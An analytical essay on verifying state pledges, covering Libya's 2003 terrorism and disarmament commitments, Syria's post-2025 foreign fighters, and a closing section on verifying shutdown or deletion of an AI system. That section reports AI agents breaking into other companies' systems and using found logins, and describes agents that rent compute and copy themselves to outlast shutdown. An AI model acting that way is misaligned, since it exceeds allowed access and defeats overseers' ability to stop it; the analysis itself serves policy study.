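On 15 August 2003, Libya's UN mission asked the Security Council in a letter to end the sanctions permanently. A blog post about the case, *Libyan August 2003 "acceptance of responsibility"* (2008), reproduces the full text. Libya wrote that it "accepts responsibility for the actions of its officials" and would pay compensation into an escrow account within days. The compensation totaled $2.7 billion. Libya also promised to answer further questions from investigators.

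The sentence about responsibility contains no statement that any Libyan official bombed the aircraft. Readers could take it as a confession or as a general statement that a government is responsible for its officials' actions, and Libya probably chose the wording because it was ambiguous.

In the letter, Libya mostly repeated its earlier promises on terrorism. It listed UN resolutions it supported and said it had joined 12 international conventions against terrorism. It also quoted a pledge it had made in a 2001 report to the Council: it would not organize, finance or commit terrorist acts, or let terrorists shelter or plan attacks on its territory. Unlike the Taliban's later promise at Doha, this pledge covered every country. As evidence that it was keeping the pledge, Libya cited the same 2001 report, which it had written itself. It did not offer to let anyone visit a former training camp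 or question an intelligence officer.

The word "renounce" does not appear in the letter, but the draft resolution welcomed Libya's "renunciation of terrorism" (UN Security Council, 2003). On 12 September the Council adopted the draft as resolution 1506 and ended the sanctions, with 13 votes in favor and France and the United States abstaining (United Nations, 2003). The Council would have needed a new resolution to bring the sanctions back.

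Washington was more cautious. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2003) announced on the day of the letter that the United States would not oppose lifting the UN sanctions, partly so that the families could be paid, but it also listed complaints about Libya's conduct. According to the State Department (2003), Secretary of State Colin Powell said Libya would stay on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism and had to keep taking "definitive action" against terrorism. The United States therefore still had a penalty available after the UN lifted its sanctions.

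### The plot against Crown Prince Abdullah

The day after Libya sent its letter, British customs officers at Heathrow stopped Abdurahman Alamoudi, an American citizen, as he tried to leave the country with $340,000 in cash. They seized the money and let him travel on to Syria, Egypt and Libya. American officers arrested him at Dulles airport, near Washington, on 28 September, 16 days after the Council ended the sanctions.

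Alamoudi had founded the American Muslim Council, an advocacy group. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Announces Plea in Terrorism Financing Case* (2004) summarizes the statement of facts he accepted when he pleaded guilty in July 2004. On 13 March 2003 he met Libyan government officials in Libya and discussed how to create "headaches" in Saudi Arabia. He later learned that the aim was to assassinate Crown Prince Abdullah. He introduced the Libyans to two Saudi dissidents in London and helped pass the dissidents hundreds of thousands of dollars in Libyan cash to finance the plot.

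Fox News' *Guilty Plea for U.S. Muslim Activist* reported that, according to the same statement, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted Abdullah dead after the two men insulted each other at an Arab League summit that month. The authorities exposed the plot before anyone could carry it out.

Alamoudi is an imperfect witness because he faced up to 23 years in prison and had agreed to cooperate, which gave him a reason to tell prosecutors something valuable. They did not charge him with the plot. He pleaded guilty to illegal dealings with Libya, lying in his citizenship application and a tax offense, and the judge gave him 23 years anyway, according to the Department of Justice's *Abdurahman Alamoudi Sentenced to Jail in Terrorism Financing Case* (2004). He had to forfeit the $340,000 in cash as proceeds of his Libyan dealings, so it is good evidence that Libya was paying him but weaker evidence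 of what it was paying for. Still, he admitted a role in an assassination plot, and people do not usually invent that about themselves.

The August letter restated a pledge Libya had made in 2001, well before the March meeting. This weakens any argument that the plot began before the letter and that the letter concerned the future. Libya's UN mission had also claimed in its *Letter, 12 May 2003, from the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2003) that Libya had carried out every Council resolution on international terrorism. If Alamoudi's account is true, Libyan officials had discussed trouble for Saudi Arabia with him two months before the May letter.

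The Council had set up no arrangement to monitor Libya's promise. The plot came to light because a courier carried a large amount of cash through an airport, was arrested six weeks later and then talked. If the Libyans had sent the money through a bank in Dubai, or chosen a courier with nothing to fear from an American court, outsiders might never have heard of the plot.

### The weapons leave Libya

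In March 2003, a few days before the US-led invasion of Iraq, the head of Libyan intelligence reportedly told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that Libya was willing to give up its unconventional weapons. Alamoudi's first meeting about Saudi Arabia took place the same month. American and British intelligence officers visited Libya in October and December 2003, saw weapons sites and interviewed scientists. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and agreed to keep only missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometers.

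Inspectors then came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reached Tripoli before the end of December. Libya told him that its nuclear program had used 12 sites, four of which it had never declared. At some of the sites, his team saw unopened crates of equipment, including dozens of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

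Most of the nuclear equipment had come from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb program. The table lists the main items.

| Item | Quantity | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Older centrifuges | 20 assembled, with parts for about 200 more | Shipped to the United States, January to March 2004 |
| Newer centrifuges | 2 received, and parts from an order for 10,000 | Shipped to the United States, January to March 2004 |
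| Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | About 2 tonnes from the Khan network | Containers shipped to the United States in the same months |
| Highly enriched reactor fuel | 13 kg | Returned to Russia, March 2004 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | 2,263 tonnes | Left in storage at Sabha, where the IAEA confirmed the contents and amount |
| Unfilled bombs for chemical agents | 3,563 | Crushed by 3 March 2004 |
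| Mustard agent | About 23 tonnes | Left in Libya for later destruction |
| Chemicals for making such agents | Over 1,300 tonnes | Left in Libya for later destruction |

The parts for the newer centrifuges did not include the spinning rotors, so Libya could not have run the machines. In January 2004 Libya also sent its nuclear weapon drawings to the United States under IAEA seal. The drawings reportedly showed a compact Chinese warhead first tested in 1966.

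Inspectors verified the destruction of the bombs about as thoroughly as they could have. Libya had started crushing them but stopped at the OPCW's request so that inspectors could watch. The inspectors recorded each bomb before bulldozers crushed the casings, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes the First Phase of Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2004). They would have noticed immediately if a listed bomb had been missing.

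Under the deal, British and American experts took away Libya's longer-range Scud-C missiles, and Libya promised to scrap its older Scud-Bs at the end of their service life. No international body inspected the missiles or looked for biological weapons, so other governments had to rely on what Libya, Britain and the United States told them.

In March 2004 the IAEA's board found Libya in breach of its earlier nuclear commitments. The board reported this to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting the breach, according to the resolution that ElBaradei (2004) forwarded. This was probably wise, because a government that expects to be punished for whatever it discloses has little reason to cooperate with inspectors.

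### "Consistent" and "not inconsistent"

The fullest account of what the inspectors could establish is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), written after nearly five years of work. By then Libya had given the agency prompt access to places and people, beyond what its agreements required. The IAEA called a Libyan statement "consistent" if it fitted all the available information, and "not inconsistent" if there was too little information to confirm it but no credible evidence against it.

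Libya's account of its later centrifuge purchases received the higher grade. The IAEA had the machines, swabs from their surfaces, payment and shipping papers, and interviews with buyers and sellers. It also tested Libya's claim that traces of enriched uranium had arrived on foreign equipment. In 2005 Pakistan sent the agency centrifuge parts to sample, and the results supported the claim.

Inspectors could confirm Libya's claims that something had never happened less firmly than its other claims. Libya said it had received only about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride from Khan's network, although the two sides had discussed 20. It also said it had never worked on the warhead design. Inspectors visited military workshops and research institutes, concluded that Libya lacked the ability to make weapon components, and found no sign that anyone had tried. These findings are fairly good evidence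 that Libya had not worked on the design, but the inspectors could have missed something.

Libya's first account of its program, from December 2003, also had gaps. It left out all contacts with the Khan network before 1995. Members of the network told the IAEA about these contacts in early 2007, and Libya then described a 1984 meeting with Khan and a deal made between 1989 and 1991. The account also omitted designs for several nuclear plants, including one that could have recovered about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. In 2006 Libya showed inspectors two boxes of microfiches containing these designs. The numbers on the boxes suggested that others were missing, but Libya said it had shown everything it received.

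Libya blamed repeated reorganizations for the missing paperwork. Its officials may have lost the files, or may have been hiding something. The inspectors found the gaps because they had other sources, such as suppliers, shipping records and engineers who had worked on the designs.

The IAEA was also concerned because much of the network's information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form and easy to copy. The United States could confirm that it had received Libya's drawings, but it could not rule out that someone had kept a copy. By September 2008 the IAEA considered its questions about Libya resolved, but it was still working toward a conclusion that the country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

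### Why conduct was harder to verify

Libya began its weapons pledge by admitting to inspectors that it had the centrifuges and telling them where they were and who had sold them. The inspectors could compare this list with what they saw and what the sellers said. Libya admitted almost nothing about terrorism, so there was no similar list of officers, safe houses or payments to check. Even if Libya had provided one, it could have reassigned officers and rented a safe house again the following week.

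Shipping equipment away also makes a pledge harder to reverse. With its centrifuges in Tennessee, Libya would have needed years and many foreign suppliers to start again, while a new assassination plot would have needed only a few officials, a courier and some cash. Suppose outsiders have a 5 percent chance each month of noticing either kind of breach. If rebuilding a centrifuge plant takes 36 months, the chance that they notice before it is finished is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84 percent. If a plot takes six months, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The real gap is probably wider, because a centrifuge program has to buy unusual parts from many countries, which makes it easier to notice than a plot.

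Secret inspections of Libya's intelligence service would have done little to close this gap. No government lets foreigners read its spies' current files, and an order to kill someone can be given without being written down.

Outsiders could also have asked Libya to name the militants it had expelled and say where they went, close the accounts it had used to pay them, and let foreign investigators interview the officers who had dealt with them. The Council asked for some of this about Lockerbie but not about Libya's other clients. These steps would have given investigators names to watch for, and Libya would have had more to lose if one of those people was later found with a large amount of cash. They would not have ruled out a new plot.

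### Why Libya complied

Outsiders' trust in Libya should have depended partly on why it gave in. American officials credited the threat of force. Gaddafi's approach came just before the invasion of Iraq, and in October 2003 a US-led operation stopped a German-owned freighter carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli. If fear was the main reason, Libya's commitment to its pledge might weaken as the threat faded.

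Others credited sanctions and years of diplomacy. Libya had signaled throughout the 1990s that it wanted better relations, and in 2002 it sent Washington direct and indirect messages about settling their differences. Its prime minister said the weapons had consumed scarce resources and would have been of limited use. On this account, Libya would keep its word as long as it valued trade and recognition more than the weapons. Gaddafi complained in November 2004 that Libya had not been properly compensated, which suggests that he was weighing what Libya had received against what it had given up.

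The explanations are compatible, and the timing doesn't show which mattered most. Gaddafi's motives mattered less for the nuclear program after March 2004, because he could not get the centrifuges back if he changed his mind. The terrorism pledge, however, depended on his motives for as long as he ruled. Neither the threat of invasion nor the hope of trade had stopped his officials from financing the plot against Abdullah, presumably because they did not expect to be caught.

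### Off the list in 2006

The US government knew about the plot long before it finished rewarding Libya. Alamoudi started cooperating after his arrest in September 2003, so some American officials may have heard his account before the weapons announcement that December. The public learned the details on 30 July 2004. Seven weeks later, President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining trade sanctions.

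Bush kept Libya on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, however. By January 2006 the remaining restrictions came mostly from that listing and a related finding about cooperation against terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Libya* (2006). Bush had already eased some of them in September 2005, when he allowed American firms to help destroy Libya's chemical weapons and cleared the refurbishment and sale of Libyan military transport planes that the United States had held.

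In the *Certification on Rescission of Libya's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2006), dated 12 May, Bush certified that Libya had not supported international terrorism during the preceding six months. *Dealing with a "Rogue State"*, an article by an American official who took part in the talks, recounts that Libya also gave assurances about the future. After the 45-day notice to Congress, Libya was removed from the list of state sponsors of terrorism in June, more than 26 years after it was first put on it.

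The simplest reason the plot did not prevent this is that the six-month test covered a period beginning in November 2005, more than two years after Alamoudi's arrest. The law did not require Bush to consider whether Libya had broken an earlier promise, so he could truthfully sign the certificate without determining what Gaddafi had ordered in 2003.

Washington had stronger reasons for taking Libya off the terrorism list. Rice (2006), in *U.S. Diplomatic Relations with Libya*, her statement as Secretary of State, credited Libya's continued commitment to renouncing terrorism and its "excellent cooperation" against common threats since September 2001. Blanchard (2006), in *Libya*, a report for Congress, described the decision as the culmination of a rapprochement that began with the weapons announcement. Washington also wanted to show other governments that a state could disarm and be rewarded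 without losing its ruler. Few would have been tempted to disarm if Libya had given up its centrifuges and stayed on the list indefinitely.

Libya did cooperate against terrorism, but this is little evidence of how it behaved itself. It reportedly gave the CIA and MI6 exceptional information on hundreds of Islamic extremists, including some linked to al-Qaida. Gaddafi is said to have believed that such extremists were planning to kill him. Like Sudan's intelligence sharing, this helped American agencies and required little sacrifice from the host. A much better test was whether Libya would show restraint toward a personal enemy such as Abdullah, and it had not.

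There is still a fair case for the removal. No later Libyan plot had come to light by 2006, and keeping Libya on the list for something its officials did in 2003 would have given it no reason to behave better afterwards. The delay from 2004 to 2006 may have served as a modest penalty, although the administration does not seem to have presented it as one. The administration could have asked for more in return, such as access to the officials who had dealt with Alamoudi.

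### The shells Libya did not declare

In March 2004 the OPCW announced that its inspectors had verified the "accuracy" of Libya's chemical weapons declaration. Libya had declared no filled munitions, according to the OPCW's *Initial Inspection in Libya Completed* (2004). Its mustard agent was stored in bulk at Ruwagha, a remote desert depot. Libya began destroying the agent only in October 2010, and in February 2011 the destruction plant broke down after a little over half had been destroyed. An uprising began around the same time, and by late that year rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi.

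On 1 November 2011 the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found what they believed to be more chemical weapons. The OPCW (2011) reported that inspectors returned to Ruwagha within days and confirmed that all the declared mustard Libya had not yet destroyed was still there after the civil war. The newly found weapons, which Libya had not declared, had been in the country throughout its nearly eight years in the treaty.

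In January 2012 inspectors examined the new finds, which included mustard agent and artillery shells, and the OPCW (2012) confirmed that the shells were chemical munitions. Accounts differ on whether the shells were loaded. CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile* quoted an OPCW spokesman as saying they were "not loaded with agents", but two years later the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) described mustard-loaded munitions that Gaddafi's government had never acknowledged. The later account is probably right, since crews had destroyed the munitions by then.

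Westcott (2014), in *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons*, gives the final count as 517 artillery projectiles, eight 250-kilogram bombs filled with mustard, and 45 plastic tubes of the agent made to fit inside bombs. Many of these had been undeclared. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013) puts the mustard in them at about 1.6 tonnes. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* reports that the new declaration raised Libya's total for the most dangerous category of material to 26.3 tonnes. The loaded munitions therefore held about 6 percent of that total.

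Libya had declared nearly everything by weight, but the missing 6 percent was the part an army could have fired. Gaddafi may have kept it as insurance, or the officials who wrote the declaration may not have known about every bunker. Nobody has published an order that would show which. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Chemical Overview* refers to two additional sites that Gaddafi hid, which makes an honest mistake somewhat less likely.

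The OPCW's 2004 announcement was correct about what Libya had declared. Its inspectors could weigh the mustard agent at Ruwagha, but a few hundred undeclared shells would fit in a handful of trucks and be easy to hide in a country more than three times the size of France. Foreign intelligence agencies did no better. There is no public sign that they knew about the shells, and British and American officials apparently found no underground chemical weapons plants at Tarhunah and Sebha, where Western allegations had placed them.

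The hidden munitions came to light only after a change of government. The new authorities had no reason to protect Gaddafi's secrets and wanted foreign help. Germany, Canada and the United States helped them restart the destruction plant. By 26 January 2014 Libya had destroyed the last of the usable munitions, about a decade after it first promised to.

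## Syria since 2025: foreign fighters and staged sanctions relief

Syria, like Libya, changed rulers after an uprising, but Syria's new rulers had reason to protect the foreign fighters Washington wanted out of the country. Those fighters had helped them overthrow Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had led Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an armed group that grew out of al-Qaida's Syrian branch. Thousands of foreigners had fought for HTS or beside it. Many were Uyghurs from the Turkistan Islamic Party, some of whose members have reportedly joined the Taliban police. By the end of August 2026, the United States had lifted most of its sanctions on Syria, and thousands of the foreigners were in the Syrian army.

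### Five requests in Riyadh

On 13 May 2025 President Trump announced that he would lift US sanctions on Syria, a day before he publicly made five requests of al-Sharaa at their meeting in Riyadh. According to the White House account held by the American Presidency Project, he urged al-Sharaa to join the Abraham Accords with Israel, tell "all foreign terrorists" to leave Syria, deport Palestinian terrorists, help prevent a resurgence of Islamic State, and take over the detention centers for Islamic State members in the northeast.

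Al-Sharaa seems to have promised much less. In the White House version quoted by Jewish Insider (2025), he recognized "shared U.S.-Syrian interests in countering terrorism", which does not commit him to expelling anyone. A week earlier, at a press conference with President Emmanuel Macron of France, he had promised that the foreign fighters would obey Syrian law and not threaten other countries. Like the asylum clause in the Doha Agreement, this would let them stay if they behaved. Syria also reportedly stopped giving senior ranks to foreigners, but it did not say whether those it had already promoted would keep their ranks.

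### How the sanctions came off

On 30 June 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14312, which ended the national emergency and the six earlier orders behind the Syria sanctions, according to *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), a summary by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. Sanctions remained on Assad, his associates and various other named people and groups. In July the State Department revoked its designation of HTS as a foreign terrorist organization.

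In November the UN Security Council took al-Sharaa and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, off its sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. The committee that normally handles such requests works by consensus, so China could have blocked this one by objecting. The United States took it to the full Council, where China would have had to veto it. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), China wanted the removal to last for a fixed period, after which the Council could review it, and Russia supported China's points. Washington did not agree, perhaps because China could have vetoed the renewal if the removal had been set to lapse without one.

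Resolution 2799 passed on 6 November with 14 votes in favor and China abstaining. One of its two operative paragraphs removes the two men from the list, and the other keeps the matter on the Council's agenda. Syria's commitments appear only in the preamble. Arab News' *UN Security Council lifts sanctions on Syrian President Ahmad Al-Sharaa* reported that the preamble welcomes Syria's commitment to counter terrorism, "including foreign terrorist fighters". The resolution does not ask anyone to report on whether Syria keeps these commitments.

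The Caesar Act of 2019 was harder to remove because only Congress could repeal it. It exposed foreign companies that invested in important parts of the Syrian economy to sanctions. The Secretary of State could waive it on national security grounds, or suspend it after certifying that seven conditions had been met. Either kind of relief lasted only 180 days unless renewed, according to Just Security. Trump signed the repeal on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense law, which the Senate had passed 77 to 20 (Ruthven 2025).

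### Eight conditions and an optional penalty

In place of the Caesar Act, the U.S. Congress required the President to certify whether Syria was meeting eight conditions.

| Subject | What the President must certify about Syria |
|---|---|
| Terrorist groups | It is taking "concrete and tangible action" with the United States against Islamic State, al-Qaida and others |
| Foreign fighters | It has removed them from senior government and security posts, or is taking steps to do so |
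| Minorities | It upholds their rights and allows them fair representation in government |
| Neighbors | It takes no unprovoked military action against them, including Israel |
| Kurdish-led forces | It is taking credible steps to carry out the March 2025 agreement to integrate them |
| Money and harboring | It acts against terrorist financing and does not knowingly fund, arm or harbor sanctioned people or groups that endanger the United States or its partners |
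| Abuses | It prosecutes those responsible for serious abuses since Assad fell |
| Drugs | It is taking "verifiable steps" against production and trafficking |

The foreign-fighter condition is much narrower than what Trump asked for in Riyadh. It covers only senior posts, so thousands of foreigners could stay in the ranks. Syria can also meet it by "taking steps". None of the conditions names Palestinian armed groups. The harboring condition would cover groups under US sanctions, such as Hamas, but only if Syria sheltered them knowingly.

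The first report was due within 90 days of the signing, by 18 March 2026. Others follow every 180 days for the rest of a four-year period, about nine in all, with the next due by mid-September. They go to five congressional committees and must be unclassified, though they can have a classified annex. The President must also tell the Syrian government what he found.

The consequences of a bad report are slight. If the President cannot certify compliance in two consecutive reports, he "may consider whether to impose targeted sanctions on individuals under existing authorities", which he could do without any report. Jewish Insider (2025) described the provision as nonbinding and noted that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had been skeptical of an unconditional repeal before he agreed to this version.

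Relief under the Caesar Act ended unless an official renewed it, whereas relief now continues unless an official decides to act. An administration that wants good relations with Damascus can therefore leave relief in place even after two bad reports. Sudan's five-track plan was stricter, because lasting relief depended on a favorable report.

Neither the administration nor the committees seem to have published a report under the new law, although two were due by mid-September 2026. The reports may exist unpublished, since the law does not require anyone to release them. In July the Congressional Research Service described the reporting requirement but did not cite a report. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the President found that foreigners had left senior posts, or what evidence he used.

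The United States removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 24 August 2026. Damascus had called the listing the last major obstacle to investment (Dalatey, 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle*). Washington therefore gave up its most valuable remaining penalty about three weeks before the second report was due. *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list* (Güngör, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the removal by citing Syria's steps against Islamic State, al-Qaida, Hezbollah and groups aligned with Iran. None of the reported reasons concerned the foreigners in Syria's army.

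### The Islamic State prisoners

Syria did take over some of the detention centers, but after a military offensive. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led force allied with the United States, had held the prisoners for years. In January 2026 government troops captured much of the SDF's territory, and on 18 January the SDF agreed to hand over prisons holding more than 8,000 Islamic State detainees. Over the next two days it gave up Shaddadi prison and al-Hol, a camp for people linked to Islamic State, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

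About 200 detainees escaped from Shaddadi, and Syria's interior ministry said it soon recaptured 81 of them. Members of the UN Security Council expressed "deep concern" about escapes but welcomed the government's efforts to restore order. By mid-February the United States had moved more than 5,700 detainees, about 70 percent of the total, to Iraq. The head of US Central Command said the transfer was critical to preventing a breakout. American commanders evidently did not want to depend on Syria's promise or on the SDF while the government and the SDF might still fight each other.

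The transfer to Iraq also left Syria with only a minority of the prisoners, so it has not had to prove that it could hold them all. The risk remains. According to FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026), the UN experts warned of danger from jihadists "released en masse from detention in Syria".

### From expulsion to enlistment

Until early May 2025, American officials wanted Syria to keep foreigners out of its security forces. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the Riyadh meeting, Trump's envoy, Thomas Barrack, told Reuters that the United States accepted foreigners joining the army. "I would say there is an understanding, with transparency," he said, according to Al Arabiya's *US gives nod to Syria to bring former opposition foreign fighters* (2025). Syrian defense officials said that about 3,500 foreigners, mainly Uyghurs, would join a new 84th Division alongside Syrians.

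*From Insurgency to Statecraft* (Shtuni 2026) cites reports that three prominent foreign fighters jointly commanded the division in mid-2025, and that at least 12 foreigners held high military posts. One of them, a Jordanian, commanded the Republican Guard, which protects al-Sharaa. Because such men have no tribe or political base in Syria, he may trust them more than he trusts Syrian officers.

Barrack does not seem to have explained publicly what he meant by transparency. At a minimum, Syria could give other governments a list of the foreigners' names, nationalities and units, and tell them when anyone left. Visitors could then ask to see a random sample of the men, as they could with the Taliban's TTP detainees. Syria does not seem to have published such a list.

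### The case for keeping them in the army

People close to al-Sharaa argued to Western officials that foreign fighters might join al-Qaida or Islamic State if Syria abandoned them. The worry was reasonable, since Islamic State's newspaper urged unhappy foreign fighters to defect to the group in May 2025, as Syria told all armed factions to merge into the army. Foreign fighters in the army have a salary to lose and a commander who should notice if they disappear, whereas expelled fighters may cross a border and disappear.

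Expelled fighters also need somewhere to go. The Uyghurs could hardly return to China, which regards their group as terrorists, and would most likely go to Afghanistan, where their overall leader lives and where Osama bin Laden went after Sudan expelled him. On this view, Washington was right to drop its request for their expulsion, which might only have moved the danger closer to al-Qaida's leaders.

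Damascus also shows some signs of control over the foreign fighters. Supporters of Abu Dujana, a well-known Uzbek trainer, say the government arrested him around August 2025. Shtuni judges that al-Sharaa has so far contained dissent among the foreigners, and that a violent break with any large part of them is unlikely.

### The case that enlistment hides a breach

Critics can answer that an enlisted fighter is still in the country, and that his enlistment is weak evidence of whom he obeys. Shtuni found that integration was "partial and largely nominal" by February 2026, and that many former rebel groups had kept their people, equipment and structure under new unit names.

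An incident in October 2025 showed that a group can carry an army unit's name without being under the government's control. Firqat al-Ghuraba, a French-speaking group of about 50 fighters, claimed to belong to the army's 82nd Division. Government forces surrounded its camp in Idlib province, reportedly after residents accused its leader or his men of kidnapping a girl. The two sides exchanged fire, Uzbek fighters arrived to defend the camp, and mediators, including other foreign fighters, arranged a truce.

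Abdul Jashari, who leads a small ethnic Albanian group, is another awkward case. The US Treasury sanctioned him as a terrorist in 2016, and Syria made him a colonel in December 2024. His group still celebrates the anniversary of the September 11 attacks on its online channels. If he keeps his rank, it is hard to see how a President could certify without qualification that Syria has met the conditions on foreign fighters and on harboring.

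Bosnia did something similar in the 1990s, when its army organized between 1,000 and 2,000 foreign fighters into their own unit. The Dayton peace agreement required them to leave, but hundreds stayed and received citizenship. A review commission later revoked the citizenship of about 420. Some veterans of the war joined al-Qaida, including two of the September 11 hijackers. Bosnia clearly broke a written duty to expel the fighters. Syria's position is more ambiguous, because al-Sharaa does not appear to have publicly promised to expel them.

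The stronger charge against Syria concerns its actual promise to counter terrorism and keep the foreigners from threatening other countries. Having foreigners in the army may be consistent with that promise if they take orders only from Damascus, but not if they still answer to al-Qaida's allies. Outsiders would need intercepted messages or defectors to tell the difference, which makes compliance much harder to confirm than Abdullah Öcalan's departure from Syria in 1998.

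### What UN monitors and China have said

Osman Bughra, a political official of the Turkistan Islamic Party, told Reuters in June 2025 that the group had dissolved, was entirely under the defense ministry and had no outside ties. But the UN Monitoring Team found that in July 2025 the party's overall leader, Abdul Haq al-Turkistani, sat on al-Qaida's governing council and still directed the party's operations in Syria, according to the Long War Journal. The Journal's *UN report shows Islamic State and Al Qaeda exploiting post-Assad chaos* reported that the Team also judged Hurras al-Din's announced dissolution "largely symbolic". Hurras al-Din was loyal to al-Qaida and had kept about 2,000 fighters.

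According to Chu Hai College, the Team's August 2026 report found that the Uyghur group was still urging its members in Syria to move to Afghanistan and that some had done so. This undermines Bughra's claim, though the group's leader does not fully control his followers if he has to urge them to come. The Team put the group's strength in the Syrian forces at about 3,500. Syrian officials had given the same number 14 months earlier for all the foreigners due to join the new division, so the Team may be repeating an old estimate, and the figure is little help in judging how many have left.

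China made its main public objection just after it abstained from a vote in November 2025. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the United States had "forced the Council to take action" to serve its own political agenda, according to the UN Security Council's *10036th meeting* (2025). He named the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement, also known as the Turkistan Islamic Party, among the foreign fighters in Syria and called on Damascus to take "practical measures". He also reminded governments that UN sanctions still obliged them to keep money and weapons from the group. On that reading, Syria may be breaking the sanctions whenever it pays or arms men who still belong to the group, and its main defense would be Bughra's claim that the group has dissolved.

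Russia's ambassador voted for the resolution and praised it for offering aid without "artificial demands or preconditions", although Russia had reportedly backed China's points in the negotiations. China has not used all its power over Syria. The UN later removed HTS itself from the sanctions list, according to Jusoor's *UN Removes HTS from its Sanctions List*, and China could have blocked the removal in the committee or the Council.

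If Syria wanted to reassure China, it could give Beijing the names of the soldiers who have left for Afghanistan. Beijing could compare the list with its own intelligence. If the list included men China had not known about, that would be good evidence that Damascus was watching them.

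## An AI system: what "shut down" or "expelled" would mean, and whether deletion can be shown

Unlike a foreign fighter in Syria's army, an AI system can be in several countries at once, because its main part is a computer file that anyone with access can copy. If a government promised to shut down or expel such a system, outsiders would have to ask what had happened to every copy.

As of early December 2026, no government seems to have publicly claimed to have done this, although one could have claimed it privately. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already broken out of their confines and into other people's computers, but that a full escape was still hypothetical.

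A host state could also harbor an AI system that had not escaped. It might let a company run a model that other governments had banned, or let criminals run a stolen one. Suppose a government has let a group run a stolen American model in a data center near its capital. Under threat of sanctions, the government announces that the system is gone.

### What the announcement would have to cover

A model is mostly its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that hold its abilities. To run, it also needs software, electricity and specialized processors called AI chips. If it acts on the internet, it needs accounts with other companies and the credentials (passwords or digital keys) that open them. The announcement could therefore mean several things, and other governments would want all of them to be true.

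| Part of the claim | Who could confirm it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system has stopped running | Inspectors in the data center | The host can restart it from stored weights |
| The host has erased the weights | Inspectors with access to every drive | They may not know about every drive |
| No copies remain at home or abroad | Nobody directly | One forgotten or hidden drive is enough |
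| Its accounts and credentials are closed | The companies that issued them | It may have accounts that nobody has listed |

Stopping a system is quick but easy to reverse. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withhold its Fable 5 model from anyone who was not a US citizen. According to Cowen, in *A Dangerous Turn in AI Regulation*, the only practical way to comply was to take the model down for everyone. As he describes it, the order did not require Anthropic to erase anything, so the company could have put the model back online as soon as the government allowed it.

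A bill in Congress the following month also focused on stopping systems. It would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The switch could stop copies a company runs itself, but probably not a stolen copy.

Outsiders can check accounts without entering the host's territory, because the companies that issued the accounts can close them and confirm that they did. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) belonging to OpenAI, another American developer, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had come across, and Hugging Face replied that it had already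 revoked them.

Drawing up a complete list of accounts is much harder. A letter to OpenAI from state attorneys general (2026) quotes a report that the agent also found four logins online and used them to enter four other services. A host could list logins like these only if it had followed nearly everything the system did.

Open accounts matter more if the system can pay for its own computing. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper, describes an agent that buys computing power, copies itself and may keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a similar warning in a report summarized in Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*. The report cites a platform called Conway, whose developers claimed in February 2026 to have built an AI that could obtain its own resources and reproduce without human help. The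 report's author thought agents' abilities were still limited then but had improved considerably since. If a system like this had rented computers abroad, the host could close its own data center and truthfully report that nothing was running there.

### A trillion numbers on one drive

Developers often keep the size of their models secret, so this example uses a round figure of one trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights fill one terabyte. Storing each weight in two bytes takes two terabytes, and storing it in half a byte takes half a terabyte, with some loss of quality. An ordinary pocket-sized portable drive can hold any of these versions.

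Copying the file is also quick. It would take about 17 minutes to a drive that writes one gigabyte per second, or a little over two hours over an internet connection of one gigabit per second.

Running the model takes much more equipment than storing it. If each AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the group needs 13 chips just to hold the weights. A copy on an unplugged drive needs no chips, electricity or network connection, so checks on those would miss it.

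Besides its weights, an AI agent may have notes and instructions stored in text files, which are far smaller and even easier to hide. Someone who had the weights but not the notes could still run the model, but it would have no record of what it had been doing.

### Why expulsion means little without deletion

When Sudan expelled Osama bin Laden in 1996, his arrival in Afghanistan proved that he had left. A stolen model's arrival in another country would prove only that someone had sent it, because copies could remain behind. The host could "expel" the model by sending the weights abroad, shipping out the servers, or ordering the group to leave with its equipment. In each case, the host and anyone who helped with the move could keep a copy.

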